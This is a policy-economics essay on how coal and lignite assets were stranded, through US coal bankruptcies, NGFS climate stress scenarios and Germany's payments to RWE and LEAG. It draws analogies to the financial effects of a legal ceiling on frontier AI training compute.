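In February 2011 Steve Leer of Arch Coal told the *Wall Street Journal* that the next ten years could be "one of the best decades we've ever had" (quoted in Houser, Bordoff and Marsters 2017, *Can Coal Make a Comeback*). Most American coal goes to power stations, but coal companies were most excited about metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use and which sold for much more. Chinese demand for steel had grown by about 16% a year for a decade.

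The three companies spent heavily on acquisitions that year, largely with borrowed money. Alpha Natural Resources paid $7.1 billion for Massey Energy and Arch paid $3.4 billion for International Coal Group, according to Rhodium Group's *The Hidden Cause of America's Coal Collapse*. Peabody Energy bought Macarthur Coal of Australia in a deal worth about $5 billion, as Industrial Info Resources reported in *Peabody Energy Bankruptcy Filing a Sign of the Times for Coal Industry*. The deals totaled about $15.5 billion, nearly half the combined market value of the four largest American miners at their peak.

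The price of metallurgical coal then fell from more than $200 a ton in 2011 to $85 at the end of 2015, as Chinese steel demand stopped growing. The lower price bankrupted companies that had borrowed heavily. Suppose a company borrows $2 billion at 8% to buy a mine that digs three million tons a year at a cost of $100 a ton. At $200 a ton, the mine earns $300 million a year, which covers the $160 million of interest. At $85, it loses $45 million a year, and the company still owes the interest.

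Arch lost $2 billion in one quarter of 2015, and in December it delayed a $90 million interest payment. It had proposed to swap its old debt for new, but a group of senior lenders objected that the terms put their return at risk, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch followed in January 2016 with $5.1 billion of debt, and Peabody filed in April with $10.1 billion, a figure from the International Business Times (2016).

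Climate policy had little to do with the American coal bankruptcies. Rhodium Group attributes 57% of the fall in the industry's revenue between 2011 and 2015 to metallurgical coal and another 6% to exports of coal for power stations. Houser and colleagues attribute 49% of the fall in coal use within the United States to cheap natural gas, 26% to lower electricity demand than expected and 18% to renewable energy. Environmental rules sped up the closure of power stations but mattered much less than these factors.

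In 2013, Leaton and colleagues pointed to credit downgrades at Alpha and Arch as a sign of how quickly a coal company's business could deteriorate, and both companies failed within three years. The warning was right that investors were paying for coal that nobody would buy. But the United States had not imposed a carbon budget, so these failures are weak evidence about what would happen if it did.

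### What the losers lost

The four largest coal miners, including Cloud Peak Energy, were worth $34 billion in 2011 and $150 million when Rhodium Group wrote, so shareholders had lost more than 99%. Lenders also lost heavily. Arch filed under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, and its restructuring plan removed more than $4.5 billion of debt. Lenders in such cases often accept shares in the reorganised company in place of their loans, so their final loss depends on what those shares are eventually worth.

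Besides their loans, the companies had obligations under federal law to pay for retired miners' health care and to restore land after surface mining. Macey and Salovaara (2019), in *Bankruptcy as Bailout*, calculate that four large coal companies shed almost $5.2 billion of these obligations between 2012 and 2017. That was 22% of all the debt the bankruptcies discharged, which implies a total of about $24 billion.

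Some coal companies began shedding liabilities years before coal prices peaked. In 2007 Peabody spun off a subsidiary, Patriot Coal, with 13% of Peabody's coal reserves and 40% of its health care obligations. A year later Arch passed Patriot 12% of its assets and 97% of its retiree and health care liabilities. Patriot then owed more than $2 billion in benefits that Peabody and Arch had promised. Its bankruptcies in 2012 and 2015 eliminated those obligations.

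Peabody did something similar in its own bankruptcy, when it moved hundreds of millions of dollars of environmental obligations to a subsidiary called Gold Fields. The trust that took over Gold Fields had about $6 million to meet claims of almost $13 billion, enough to pay about a twentieth of a cent on the dollar. At least $745 million of those claims were for environmental damage.

Mine clean-up should have been better protected, because mining companies must provide reclamation bonds, which guarantee that the land will be restored even if the company fails. However, a company that looked financially strong could "self-bond", offering its own promise in place of an insurer's. That promise is worth least when the company goes bankrupt, and the Sightline Institute, an environmental think tank, pointed out that the public could then have to pay. Some firms qualified on the strength of a subsidiary's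 finances, according to *Bankruptcy's Role in the Growing Dilemma of Self-Bonding in the Coal Industry*.

Peabody and Arch had moved their obligations to retired miners and for repairing damaged land to companies that could not pay. As a result, those obligations took losses before some ordinary lenders did, contrary to the usual order. Houser and colleagues counted more than 100,000 retired miners and dependents whose pensions and health care were threatened by the recent bankruptcies. After Murray Energy later failed, Congress resolved to pay $10 billion to save the miners' union pension fund, The New Republic reported.

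### Why the damage did not spread

The simplest reason is size, since the $24 billion of discharged debt was perhaps a tenth of the lower estimate for subprime assets and was discharged over several years. Lenders also had warning. The rating agency Moody's downgraded Alpha and Arch in the first half of 2012, more than three years before they filed, so anyone who bought their debt after that knew it was risky. The companies kept mining during bankruptcy, and power companies that wanted to burn less coal could buy gas.

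Semieniuk and colleagues argue more generally that old industries often collapse without a financial crisis because investors are earning money in the new industries that replace them. That was true of coal, whose losses were largely the gas industry's gains. It might not be true of a limit on frontier training, because AI has been the growing industry in many portfolios and the limit would apply to every rival developer at once. AI borrowing is also much larger than coal's ever was, with more than $680 billion of new debt by October 2026 alone.

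Coal towns had no such protection, so financial stability alone doesn't show that an industry has closed well. US coal mining employment fell from more than 130,000 at the end of 2011 to just over 70,000 by 2017, and falling tax revenue led to teacher layoffs and cuts in services.

### The compute counterpart of a carbon budget

In AI, a legal ceiling on training would correspond to the carbon budget, and installed chips to fossil fuel reserves. The equivalent of unburnable reserves would be the income that owners expect from training runs above the ceiling.

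Unlike a carbon budget, which limits total emissions, the proposed compute ceilings limit the size of a single training run. How much hardware they would strand depends on where governments set them. Suppose a chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the lowest published ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 2.3 days. It would need more than six years to reach the highest, 10²⁷, and the chips would be obsolete by then. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the highest ceiling in about 230 days. The lowest ceiling would therefore rule out almost all the frontier work these clusters were built for, and the highest would barely restrict the smaller cluster.

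A more important difference is that chips barred from frontier training can still run models, while unburnable coal has few other uses. The example cluster lost only a third of its present value when it switched from training to inference, whereas a coal seam that nobody may mine is worth close to nothing. The HSBC analysis suggests some caution, because most of the loss it estimated came from a lower price for the oil that companies went on selling. If many training clusters switched to inference, they could push down its price in the same way, and then even owners who had never trained a model would lose money.

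However, a chip that sits idle for three years loses most of its value, while coal can stay in the ground for fifty years and still be burned if the law changes. A shutdown that governments intended to be temporary would therefore strand chips permanently.

The short life of chips also strengthens the shareholder's old argument about near-term earnings. The example cluster has three years left. If a halt to frontier training starts immediately, the owner forgoes $2.60 billion. If governments announce the halt now but start it in two years, the owner loses only the difference between training and inference income in the third year, which is worth $0.80 billion today. With three years' notice, the owner loses nothing. Data centres and their leases last much longer, so they resemble oil reserves more closely than chips do.

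Advance notice of a ceiling would give developers reason to finish their largest runs before it took effect, much as the oil producers in *A Run on Fossil Fuel* pump faster. Unlike burnt oil, a model trained in the rush would remain in use after the ceiling took effect, so a government worried about dangerous models would have to weigh this risk when considering a long notice period.

Investors could already weigh these possibilities as Leaton and colleagues suggested. Suppose an investor puts the chance of a halt to frontier training at 20% and the chance of a complete shutdown at 5%. The example cluster is then worth

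0.75 × 7.80 + 0.20 × 5.20 + 0.05 × 0 = $6.89 billion,

or 12% less than the owner's figure. The small chance of a shutdown accounts for $0.39 billion of the reduction, nearly as much as the $0.52 billion from the much likelier halt.

To do this for a real company, an investor would need to know how much of its compute is for frontier training and whether the same chips could serve customers. The central banks have counted what AI companies owe, but those figures show neither. Regulators could require companies to report both, as Carbon Tracker wanted them to do for the carbon in reserves. Reporting would cost little, though coal and oil companies avoided the equivalent rule for at least eleven years.

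The history of self-bonding matters if an agreement gives owners duties as well as limits, such as a duty to pay for monitored storage or verified destruction of chips. Many data centres already belong to separate companies with few other assets, so a developer could easily leave such a duty with a company that cannot pay. Macey and Salovaara suggest giving courts longer to undo such transfers and giving the government a secured claim on the company's assets, but they think neither would be enough alone. If owners had to buy a guarantee from an outside insurer before installing the chips, the money would at least be out of the developer's reach.

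## Orderly and disorderly transitions in central bank scenarios

Carbon Tracker asked whether governments would act. Lenders also care how governments act, because a limit announced years ahead gives them time to get their money back. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of central banks and financial supervisors founded in Paris in December 2017, studies the effects of this timing. It had 147 members, according to a statement on its scenarios (NGFS, 2025).

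The scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) distinguish physical risk from transition risk. Physical risk is the risk of loss from climate change itself, for example through floods or failed harvests. Transition risk is the risk of loss from a change in policy, technology or demand. The NGFS calls a transition orderly if governments introduce climate policies early and tighten them gradually. In a disorderly transition, policies come late or differ between countries and sectors.

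### From a climate policy to a bad loan

Each long-term scenario starts with a policy path, such as reaching net zero global CO2 emissions around 2050. The modellers summarise all the laws that might achieve this in a shadow carbon price, the price per tonne of CO2 that would cut emissions as much as the real mix of taxes, bans and subsidies. A law that closes coal plants therefore appears as a high carbon price, even if nobody pays a carbon tax.

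Three energy and land-use models then calculate how the world could meet its energy demand on that path. A coal plant emits roughly a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so a price of $150 a tonne adds about $150 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. In the models, cheaper low-carbon plants replace most coal plants. The results feed into NiGEM, a macroeconomic model that calculates GDP, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and share prices for each region.

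The bank usually does the last step itself, multiplying the amount lent to each group of borrowers by the chance of default and by the share of the loan it would lose in a default. If a bank has lent $10 billion to coal companies, expects 2% of them to default in a year and would lose 60% of each failed loan, its expected loss is $120 million a year. If the scenario raises the default rate to 10%, the expected loss rises to $600 million, which the bank can compare with its profits and capital.

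In the ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test*, 41 banks projected combined losses of about €70 billion from a sudden rise in carbon prices, a drought and a flood. The ECB warned that this figure understated the risk. About 60% of participating banks had no framework for climate stress tests. The Bank of England ran a similar test with a thirty-year horizon and concluded that early, well-managed action would cost banks and insurers least.

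These tests did not directly force banks to hold more capital, but supervisors are moving in that direction. *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) reports on a guide for supervisors that the NGFS published in September. A climate risk buffer would add to the regulatory capital that absorbs a bank's losses.

### Acting now and acting late

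In the NGFS's main orderly scenario, Net Zero 2050, governments act immediately. In its disorderly counterpart, Delayed Transition, emissions do not fall before 2030, and strict policies are then needed to keep warming below 2°C.

Waiting to cut emissions makes the transition more expensive because the cuts must then be faster. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and has a remaining carbon budget of 600 billion tonnes. If it starts now, it can reach zero in a straight line over thirty years, cutting 1.33 billion tonnes each year. If it waits five years, it uses up 200 billion tonnes of the budget and must reach zero over the following twenty years, cutting 2 billion tonnes each year. These cuts are 50% faster, and they also strand power plants that companies built during the delay. This is why, as the NGFS notes, disorderly scenarios usually need a higher carbon price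 to reach the same temperature.

Net Zero 2050 is also costly. In a report on the scenarios' main findings, the NGFS gives a carbon price of at least $150 a tonne in every region by 2030 and at least $450 by 2050. Transition costs leave world GDP up to 1.6% below the baseline in 2050. The loss is under 1% in Fragmented World, another late-action scenario, in which countries with net-zero targets meet about 80% of them and the rest keep their current policies. But warming at the end of the century is about 2.4°C in Fragmented World, compared with 1.5°C in Net Zero 2050, so the smaller loss mostly reflects weaker climate action. Delayed Transition is a fairer test of how timing affects costs because it still limits warming to below 2°C.

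The NGFS used to present Net Zero 2050 as a scenario with low transition risk. In a cover note to its explanatory documents, the NGFS (2025) rated the risk medium to high and called the scenario "as orderly as still possible". Governments had cut emissions too slowly, so carbon prices in the scenario had to be higher than in earlier versions.

Even on this path, American share prices fall by 6% to 15% when carbon pricing starts, depending on the energy model, and Chinese ones by 4% to 10%. Unemployment in the United States rises by up to 0.7 percentage points. Share prices reflect profits expected many years ahead, so they fall as soon as investors believe the policy will be carried out, however slowly it tightens. Gradual tightening mainly helps lenders and workers, who lose only when a company runs short of money.

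### A shock in 2027

Thirty-year scenarios are awkward for a bank whose loans mostly mature within five. In May 2025 the NGFS added short-term scenarios, which cover the years to 2030. BBVA Research's *NGFS Short-Term Scenarios* (2025) lists four besides the baseline:

- Highway to Paris is an orderly transition in line with the Paris climate agreement.
- In Sudden Wake-Up Call, the transition starts three years late and then moves too fast.
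- In Diverging Realities, disasters in some regions interrupt the supply of minerals that advanced economies need for their own transition.
- In Disasters and Policy Stagnation, extreme weather strikes while climate policy stands still.

The Sudden Wake-Up Call scenario is the closest to what AI investors might fear. Governments do little until 2027, then tighten policy abruptly and surprise investors. That year, according to an NGFS (2025) infographic, world GDP falls 1.2% below the baseline and unemployment rises by 1.3 percentage points. In a world economy of roughly $115 trillion, that is about $1.4 trillion of lost output. The loss in Net Zero 2050 is similar in size but takes until 2050 to build up, although the two estimates come from different models.

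Lenders then make the shock worse. The carbon price cuts the profits of high-emission companies, so lenders expect more defaults and charge more interest. The companies invest less and some cannot refinance their debts, which lowers output further. A summary on PreventionWeb, the UN's disaster risk website, reports that financing costs for the coal sector rise by more than 8 percentage points worldwide. In Europe they rise by only 1.6 points, presumably because European coal companies have paid for their emissions since 2005 and their lenders have had time to adjust.

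If interest rates on its debt rose by 8 percentage points, a coal company refinancing $1 billion would pay $80 million more in interest each year. If lenders lose 60% of a loan in a default, and the whole increase pays them for that risk, they expect about 13 more companies in every hundred to default each year. Some of the increase probably pays for uncertainty instead, so 13 is an upper estimate. If shareholders also wanted a return 8 points higher, the share value of a company with constant profits would fall by about half, from 13 times its yearly profit to 6.5 times.

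In Sudden Wake-Up Call, European output falls slightly and inflation rises. The economy does much worse in Disasters and Policy Stagnation, where GDP losses reach 4.8%. But the European average in Sudden Wake-Up Call would understate the risk to banks with large loans to coal companies. The NGFS attributes the financial stress in that scenario to the knock-on effects of risks concentrated in high-emission sectors.

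### Mild results and a retracted study

Critics have long complained that the scenarios understate the economic damage from climate change. Carbon Tracker started from a 30% loss of world GDP by 2100 and calculated that the economy would still grow by about 2.65% a year, compared with 3% historically, while temperatures rose by 3°C. Compounding gives a figure closer to 2.5%, but the complaint still holds, because the world would be more than six times as rich as today in a climate that many scientists call catastrophic.

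Carbon Tracker also found that the short-term scenarios leave out climate tipping points, such as the collapse of an ocean current, and capture government defaults poorly. The scenarios allow a state's default risk to be approximated from the default risks of its industries, which would miss much of the danger to a government that depends on oil revenue. The NGFS acknowledges that it leaves out tipping points. It says many take centuries to unfold, beyond the horizon of its scenarios, and warns that the economic damage could be worse than the scenarios show.

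The shadow carbon price is another weakness, and it matters more for the coal cases that follow. If one government closes a coal plant by law and pays its owner $500 million, while another taxes an identical plant until it closes, both plants may have the same shadow price. But the first owner can repay its lenders, and the second may be unable to. A scenario built on one price can therefore show which plants will close without reliably showing which owners will go bankrupt.

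The most public dispute was over physical damage. The fifth version of the long-term scenarios, published in November 2024, used a damage function (an equation that converts warming into lost GDP) from a *Nature* paper by Kotz and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute. Two critiques followed in August 2025. One found that the results depended heavily on faulty data for a single country, Uzbekistan. Pielke (2025), a persistent critic of climate economics, reports in *Too Big to Fail* that correcting those data cut the estimated damage in 2100 by about two-thirds. According to the other critique, the paper understated its uncertainty because neighbouring regions' economies move together and so are not independent evidence.

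The researchers revised the paper, and the NGFS (2024) told users in a notice that the changes had "limited impacts on results". According to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025), the changes pointed to smaller damage, and *Nature* considered them too substantial for a simple correction. The researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version, according to *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) from the Potsdam Institute (PIK).

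The NGFS responded the same day. It warned users about the physical-damage figures and pointed out that results for transition risk alone did not depend on the paper, apart from one model run that combines transition and physical risk. It also announced an independent scientific advisory committee and promised a new method in the next long-term scenarios. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* argues that a dispute over the size of the damage does not remove the threat. That is fair, but the size still matters a good deal because the case for acting early rests on the damage it avoids.

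The sixth version of the NGFS scenarios was due at the end of 2026. PIK's *NGFS VI (CW)* describes an update project that runs until 31 December, and the NGFS's list of publications, whose newest entry dates from 19 October 2026, does not include the sixth version. The new version will have to deal with a less cooperative world than the scenarios usually assume. BBVA Research had already criticised the short-term scenarios for outdated narratives that overlooked how far countries' policies had diverged. In its July 2026 strategy for the next two years, the NGFS wrote that transitions were losing momentum in several jurisdictions and diverging across countries.

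### Is gradual always safer?

The NGFS's labels combine timing and pace, which can vary independently. An orderly transition is both early and gradual, while Sudden Wake-Up Call is both late and sudden. Its high cost may come from the three-year delay, the surprise, or both. None of these scenarios includes an early, sudden limit, which might be cheaper than a late, gradual one because companies would have built less before it took effect.

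The case for a gradual limit is strongest when assets wear out quickly. If a company replaces a fifth of its equipment every year, a limit that tightens over five years can apply mostly to equipment the company has not bought yet. Lenders can shorten or reprice loans at renewal, and banks can build capital from profits. Workers can retire or retrain. This depends on owners believing the schedule and stopping purchases of equipment it will forbid.

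Investors often have good reason to doubt a gradual schedule, because it has to survive several elections while the industry it restricts keeps enough money to lobby against it. If they expect the government to give way, they keep building, and the limit strands more capital when it finally binds. The NGFS's remark about lost momentum suggests that such doubts about climate policy were sensible. A government can make a schedule more credible by writing it into contracts with owners, but this costs it money.

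Delay is especially expensive in a fast-growing industry. Coal capacity in rich countries was flat or shrinking when governments began to close it, so a few years' delay added little to the stock. At the AI spending rate expected for 2026, delaying a limit by two years would add another $1.5 trillion of buildings and equipment.

A gradual limit also lets some of the harm continue. This is tolerable for climate change, since one more year of emissions adds a little more warming. It is harder to accept if a single dangerous model could cause the harm, as the researchers who propose the lowest training ceilings believe. People who disagree about how likely such a model is in the next few years will therefore also disagree about notice periods, even with good financial models.

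### The green paradox

In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn gave another reason to doubt gradual limits, which he called the green paradox. Owners of coal or oil who expect a climate policy to make later sales less profitable sell more now, as the producers in *A Run on Fossil Fuel* do. The extra supply lowers today's price, so people burn more, and a policy meant to cut emissions raises them for a while.

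Suppose an owner can earn $45 on a tonne of coal today or $100 in ten years. At a discount rate of 7.5%, the later sale is worth $48.50 today, so the owner waits. If the government then announces a tax of $30 a tonne starting within the decade, the later sale is worth only $34, and the owner digs the coal up now. If the $30 tax started immediately, a sale today would earn only $15, so the owner would still wait.

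There is some evidence for the paradox, but it is rather weak. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, studied the American Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990 and which capped power plants' sulphur emissions from 1995. If the theory held, owners of high-sulphur coal would have hurried to sell it before the cap took effect. Coal prices did fall, and power plants may have burned somewhat more coal, but the researchers found no increase in the use of high-sulphur coal. They concluded that the mechanism probably operated, but that market conditions and other regulations kept it from raising emissions.

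*Green expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) studied the collapse of an American climate bill in the Senate in April 2010. Coal futures rose on the news, which suggests that traders had expected the bill to pass and had run down their coal stocks. Lemoine estimated that this expectation had added more than 12 million tonnes of CO2 emissions before the bill failed, or about 0.2% of what the United States emits in a year.

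Such small effects arise partly because coal companies cannot speed up much. A mine's machines and railway line limit its output, and an owner will not pay for more capacity if a ban is coming. Coal is also so plentiful that most of its price covers the cost of digging it up, so an owner has little future profit to protect. The paradox should be stronger where the capacity already exists and the last permitted use is very valuable.

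### A limit on frontier training, done well and badly

Both conditions hold for AI training. The chips are already installed, developers can move them from serving customers or running small experiments to one large training run, and a model trained just before the deadline might be the best anyone could legally sell for years.

AI companies have already rushed to beat a deadline. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared Washington would tighten its export controls, which it did that October. They feared a limit on buying chips rather than using them, but it gave them the same incentive to act before it took effect.

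The length of notice largely determines the size of the last model. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips would exceed the compute used for GPT-4 in five days. With 30 days' notice it could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and with a year's notice 1.6 × 10²⁷. A developer that diverted chips from its customers could train a larger model. It would probably also cut short its safety tests, since a model still in testing on the last day might never be released.

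Governments face this problem when they raise taxes on alcohol or tobacco, so they often add rules against stockpiling or apply the new rate the same evening. The equivalent for AI would be an immediate freeze on training runs larger than the largest so far. Owners would lose the income they expected from bigger models but could keep training at today's size, so the freeze alone would strand fairly little compute. The ceiling could then fall on a published schedule.

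An orderly limit might therefore begin with a sudden freeze and then tighten gradually. For example, the main AI countries could agree to the freeze and then lower the ceiling each year for three years. The largest clusters would move to inference in batches, giving customers time to find uses for the extra compute. Lenders would know which steps come before each loan matures. Shares in AI developers and chipmakers would still fall on the first day, as shares do in the Net Zero 2050 scenario.

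In a disorderly version, governments set no limit for several years while companies keep borrowing and building. Then a serious accident leads a few governments to ban frontier training within weeks, each with its own threshold. The owners of all the affected clusters look for customers in the same month. Lenders cannot tell which developers will survive, so they raise rates for all of them, and some developers try to move their training to countries without a ban.

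The example cluster illustrates the difference. Its owner owes $5 billion and would earn $2 billion a year from inference. Suppose that in a disorderly switch the price of inference falls by 30% in the first year, is still 15% down in the second and recovers in the third. Suppose also that lenders' required return rises by 8 points, from 7.5% to 15.5%, as coal companies' financing costs do in Sudden Wake-Up Call. The table gives the present value of the cluster's remaining income in billions of dollars.

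| Price of inference | Required return 7.5% | Required return 15.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Holds steady | 5.20 | 4.53 |
| Falls 30%, then recovers | 4.38 | 3.78 |

Only the first figure covers the debt. In the worst case lenders would lose $1.22 billion, under the same law as in the case where they lose nothing. The higher return matters only if the loan falls due or the lenders have to sell, since lenders who could wait would still collect whatever income the cluster earned. In a disorderly switch, central banks could therefore lend against such clusters until the panic passed, though they would have to judge which price falls were temporary.

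These assumptions are invented, and nobody can calibrate them as the NGFS did for coal, because no market has yet absorbed so much compute at once. A stress test could still follow the NGFS's steps by setting a ceiling for each year, then estimating how many chips it frees and the effects on the price of inference, developers' revenue and finally defaults. The test would have to treat each developer separately instead of relying on a shadow price, because a company can pay a carbon tax and go on emitting, but it cannot pay to train under a ban on large runs.

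The losses would also reach countries that own few of the clusters. In the Net Zero 2050 scenario, the Middle East and Africa have some of the lowest carbon prices but some of the largest falls in GDP, because they sell the fuel that others stop buying. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the advanced chips and memory in AI servers, would be in a similar position. A coalition that wanted their support for an orderly limit would probably have to consider their losses as well as those of its own investors.

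## Germany's payments to RWE and LEAG for closing lignite plants

In the central banks' scenarios, a coal plant closes when a carbon price makes it unprofitable. Germany considered this approach for its lignite plants but decided to pay their owners to close them. Lignite, or brown coal, gives so little heat for its weight that power companies burn it next to the mine. It supplied about a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2022 and caused about half of the power sector's CO2 emissions in 2021. Two companies owned around 90% of the capacity: RWE, in the Rhineland, and LEAG, mostly in Lusatia, near the Polish border.

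The government promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. Both sums are State aid (public money that favours particular firms), which generally needs the European Commission's approval. To get approval, Germany had to show that neither company would receive more than it lost by closing early. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), which approved RWE's payment in December 2023, sets out that calculation and the objections to it.

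### From the Coal Commission to a contract

In June 2018 the German government appointed the Coal Commission, a panel of social, political and economic representatives. In January 2019 the panel proposed that Germany end coal power by 2038, negotiating closures with the lignite companies and holding auctions for hard-coal plants. A closure law followed in August 2020. It limited lignite capacity to 15 gigawatts at the end of 2022, 9 in April 2030 and zero by the end of 2038, and specified the sums RWE and LEAG would receive. Parliament approved a contract with the two companies in January 2021.

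Germany rejected three other ways of closing the plants. It could have relied on the EU's carbon market, in which power companies buy a permit for each tonne of CO2, but that would have cut emissions somewhere in Europe without meeting Germany's own target. A national floor under the carbon price would have raised costs for German industry, and the government could easily have set it too low to close the plants or so high that many might have closed at once. Closure without payment would have interfered more with the owners' property rights and probably led to lawsuits. Germany wanted above all to know when each plant would close, which a carbon price cannot guarantee.

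Germany decided against auctions for large lignite plants. A hard-coal plant can import fuel from as far away as Australia, so it can close without affecting the others. RWE's lignite plants burn coal from its own mines, which take years to replan. There were also only two large potential bidders, and RWE was the only one in the Rhineland, so an auction there would have let it more or less set its own price.

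Besides setting closure dates, the contract had both companies give up the right to sue, including before international tribunals. Germany could bring closures in the 2030s forward by up to three years at no extra cost if it gave five years' notice. To protect the money for restoring mines, LEAG's compensation goes to special companies pledged to the states of Brandenburg and Saxony, out of LEAG's reach. Peabody, by contrast, had left its clean-up duties with a subsidiary that could not pay.

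RWE closed six units between December 2020 and December 2022 without receiving any money, because the contract allowed payment only after the European Commission approved it. RWE was evidently confident that it would be paid.

### What RWE receives

Germany is paying RWE €2.6 billion in ten instalments, €173 million for each year from 2020 to 2023 and €318 million for each year from 2024 to 2029. It put their present value at €1.7 billion, using a discount rate of 7.5%. It estimated the forgone profit of eight RWE units at €2.2 billion, so the payments appeared to be worth about a fifth less than the loss.

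The margin may be smaller than that. If RWE received the first four instalments together at the end of 2023, discounting all ten at 7.5% to the end of 2022 gives about €2.0 billion. Inflation probably explains part of the difference, since Germany says it further reduces the value of the later instalments, but a discount rate normally allows for inflation already. The Commission also declined to count profits from 2026, which left about €2.0 billion of forgone profit, roughly equal to the discounted payment. The Commission's conclusion could still be right, because the estimate leaves out seven units that close later, income from selling heat, and the cost of replanning the mines.

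### The forgone-profit formula

The consultancy r2b calculated these profits for the German government in December 2022. For each unit and each year after closure, it worked out

output × (electricity price − fuel cost − cost of CO2 permits) − fixed costs

and discounted the result to 2022. It stopped at the end of 2026, and never went more than three years past a unit's closure.

r2b took the prices of electricity and CO2 permits from futures, which are contracts for delivery at a fixed price in a later month, quarter or year. For units that had already closed, it mostly averaged the futures prices of the two weeks before closure. For the others it used prices from 21 October to 4 November 2022. German power companies routinely sell electricity up to three years ahead, so these were prices RWE could have locked in, rather than mere forecasts, if it had been allowed to keep the plants open.

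Fuel cost €6.20 for each megawatt-hour of heat, of which €4.70 was the fixed cost of running the mine. Germany's earlier calculation had left out fixed mining costs and so overstated the profit. r2b also lowered the electricity price in its calculation, by 1.7% for 2023 and 3.2% for 2026, because the plants would have added cheap electricity to the market and reduced the price if they had stayed open. RWE therefore could not claim profits at prices that its own closures had raised.

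The answer depends heavily on the date, as average market prices show. The table assumes a 300-megawatt unit that runs 7,000 hours a year and turns 40% of the heat in its coal into electricity, so it emits about a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour. Prices and costs are in euros per megawatt-hour of electricity. The margins exclude the unit's own fixed costs.

| Year | Electricity price | CO2 permits | Fuel | Margin | Unit's margin for the year |
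|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30.5 | 25.1 | 15.5 | −10.1 | −€21 million |
| 2021 | 96.8 | 53.1 | 15.5 | 28.2 | €59 million |
| 2022 | 235.4 | 81.2 | 15.5 | 138.7 | €291 million |

The same unit loses money at 2020 prices and makes a large profit at 2022 prices. Germany claimed no forgone profit for Niederaußem D, which closed at the end of 2020. The discount rate matters much less than prices over so few years. Germany used 7.5%, although a study by KPMG put the industry average at 5.2% and RWE used 3.5% in its own calculations.

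### The calculation Germany tried first

Germany had originally justified the same €2.6 billion with a model of the European electricity market. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), which opened the investigation, reports that the model put the present value of RWE's forgone profit at €1.525 billion, compared with €1.337 billion for the payment. The model assumed that RWE's units would have run for 48 to 70 years, the last until 2061. The 2023 decision calls these additional years, but they are total lifetimes, since RWE's newest units opened in 2012.

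The European Commission doubted the plant lifetimes in Germany's model of forgone profits. Another study that Germany had commissioned, on the cost of restoring mines, assumed lifetimes of 40 to 55 years. Niederaußem D had opened in 1968, and the model counted 14 more years of profit from it, although Germany could not confirm that the unit would meet the pollution standards due in August 2021. Excluding the four units closing after 2030 reduced RWE's estimated forgone profit to €0.64 billion, less than half the value of the payment.

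The prices were out of date too. They came largely from a 2018 forecast in which CO2 cost $25 a tonne in 2025 and $43 in 2040, while the actual price averaged €81 in 2022. Germany had supplied figures for only two units and had not shown how the result changed with different assumptions. The Commission also asked whether a 7.5% discount rate was high enough to account for the uncertainty. The rate matters a great deal over such long periods, since a profit of €100 million in 2051 was worth about €11 million in 2020 at 7.5%, but €34 million at RWE's 3.5%.

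The later calculation avoided these problems by leaving out all profits after 2026. The Commission accepted that it could check three years of futures prices but not four decades of modelled ones. Eight local energy companies objected that Germany had promised the money under completely different conditions and was now using the high prices caused by Russia's war on Ukraine to justify it.

They had a point, since the sum stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. Estimates also differed widely. In 2019 RWE put its lost profits at €5.5 billion and its additional costs at €3.2 billion. Greenpeace changed three of Germany's original assumptions (prices, the fixed costs that closure would save, and the number of years to compensate) and arrived at no more than €154 million, about one thirty-sixth of RWE's figure for lost profits. The formula probably made a negotiated sum look calculated.

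### Closing three units eight years earlier

In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units, with a combined capacity of about three gigawatts, in March 2030 instead of December 2038. Germany paid nothing extra, but in exchange it let RWE run two older units at Neurath, which were due to close at the end of 2022, for another 15 months while Europe was short of gas and electricity was expensive.

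Germany argued that the extra income from the older units would help offset the losses of the 2030s. This is plausible at the prices of the time. For part of the period, a German law took 90% of power companies' revenue from lignite above about €160 a megawatt-hour. At that price and the costs in the table, the two units would earn about €0.7 billion in 15 months. RWE also got its compensation sooner than under the original contract, which had spread it over 15 equal instalments ending in 2034. At a 7.5% discount rate, the faster schedule was worth about €0.2 billion to RWE, so the deal had a small cost for Germany.

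RWE had already agreed that Germany could bring these closures forward by three years without paying. Even so, it gave up almost six further years of production from its best plants for fairly little. In the 2021 model, €0.9 billion of RWE's forgone profit, more than half the total, came from years after these units and one other were due to close. Profits in the 2030s should be worth more today than profits in the 2040s and 2050s. With carbon prices rising, both sides probably expected much lower profits from lignite than the model had projected.

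### LEAG's fixed and conditional payments

LEAG's plants close later than RWE's, some not until the end of 2038, so Germany could not rely on three years of futures prices. The Commission's 2022 guidelines also require the government to update the calculation with recent assumptions if a plant closes more than three years after the award, unless exceptional circumstances justify an exemption. RWE's calculation did not need an update because all eight units in it were due to close within three years of the award.

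LEAG asked for an exemption, arguing that closing a whole industry was exceptional, that contracts exist to settle who bears the risk of changing prices, and that an update would reopen the whole agreement. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, wanted each instalment to be based on the profits the plants would actually have made, up to a maximum.

The Commission approved LEAG's payment in November 2025 in a form closer to what ClientEarth had asked for. About €1.2 billion is fixed and covers mine restoration and costs for workers. LEAG receives the rest, up to €550 million, only if it can show lost profit.

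| | RWE | LEAG |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum payment | €2.6 billion | €1.75 billion |
| Fixed part | €2.6 billion | About €1.2 billion |
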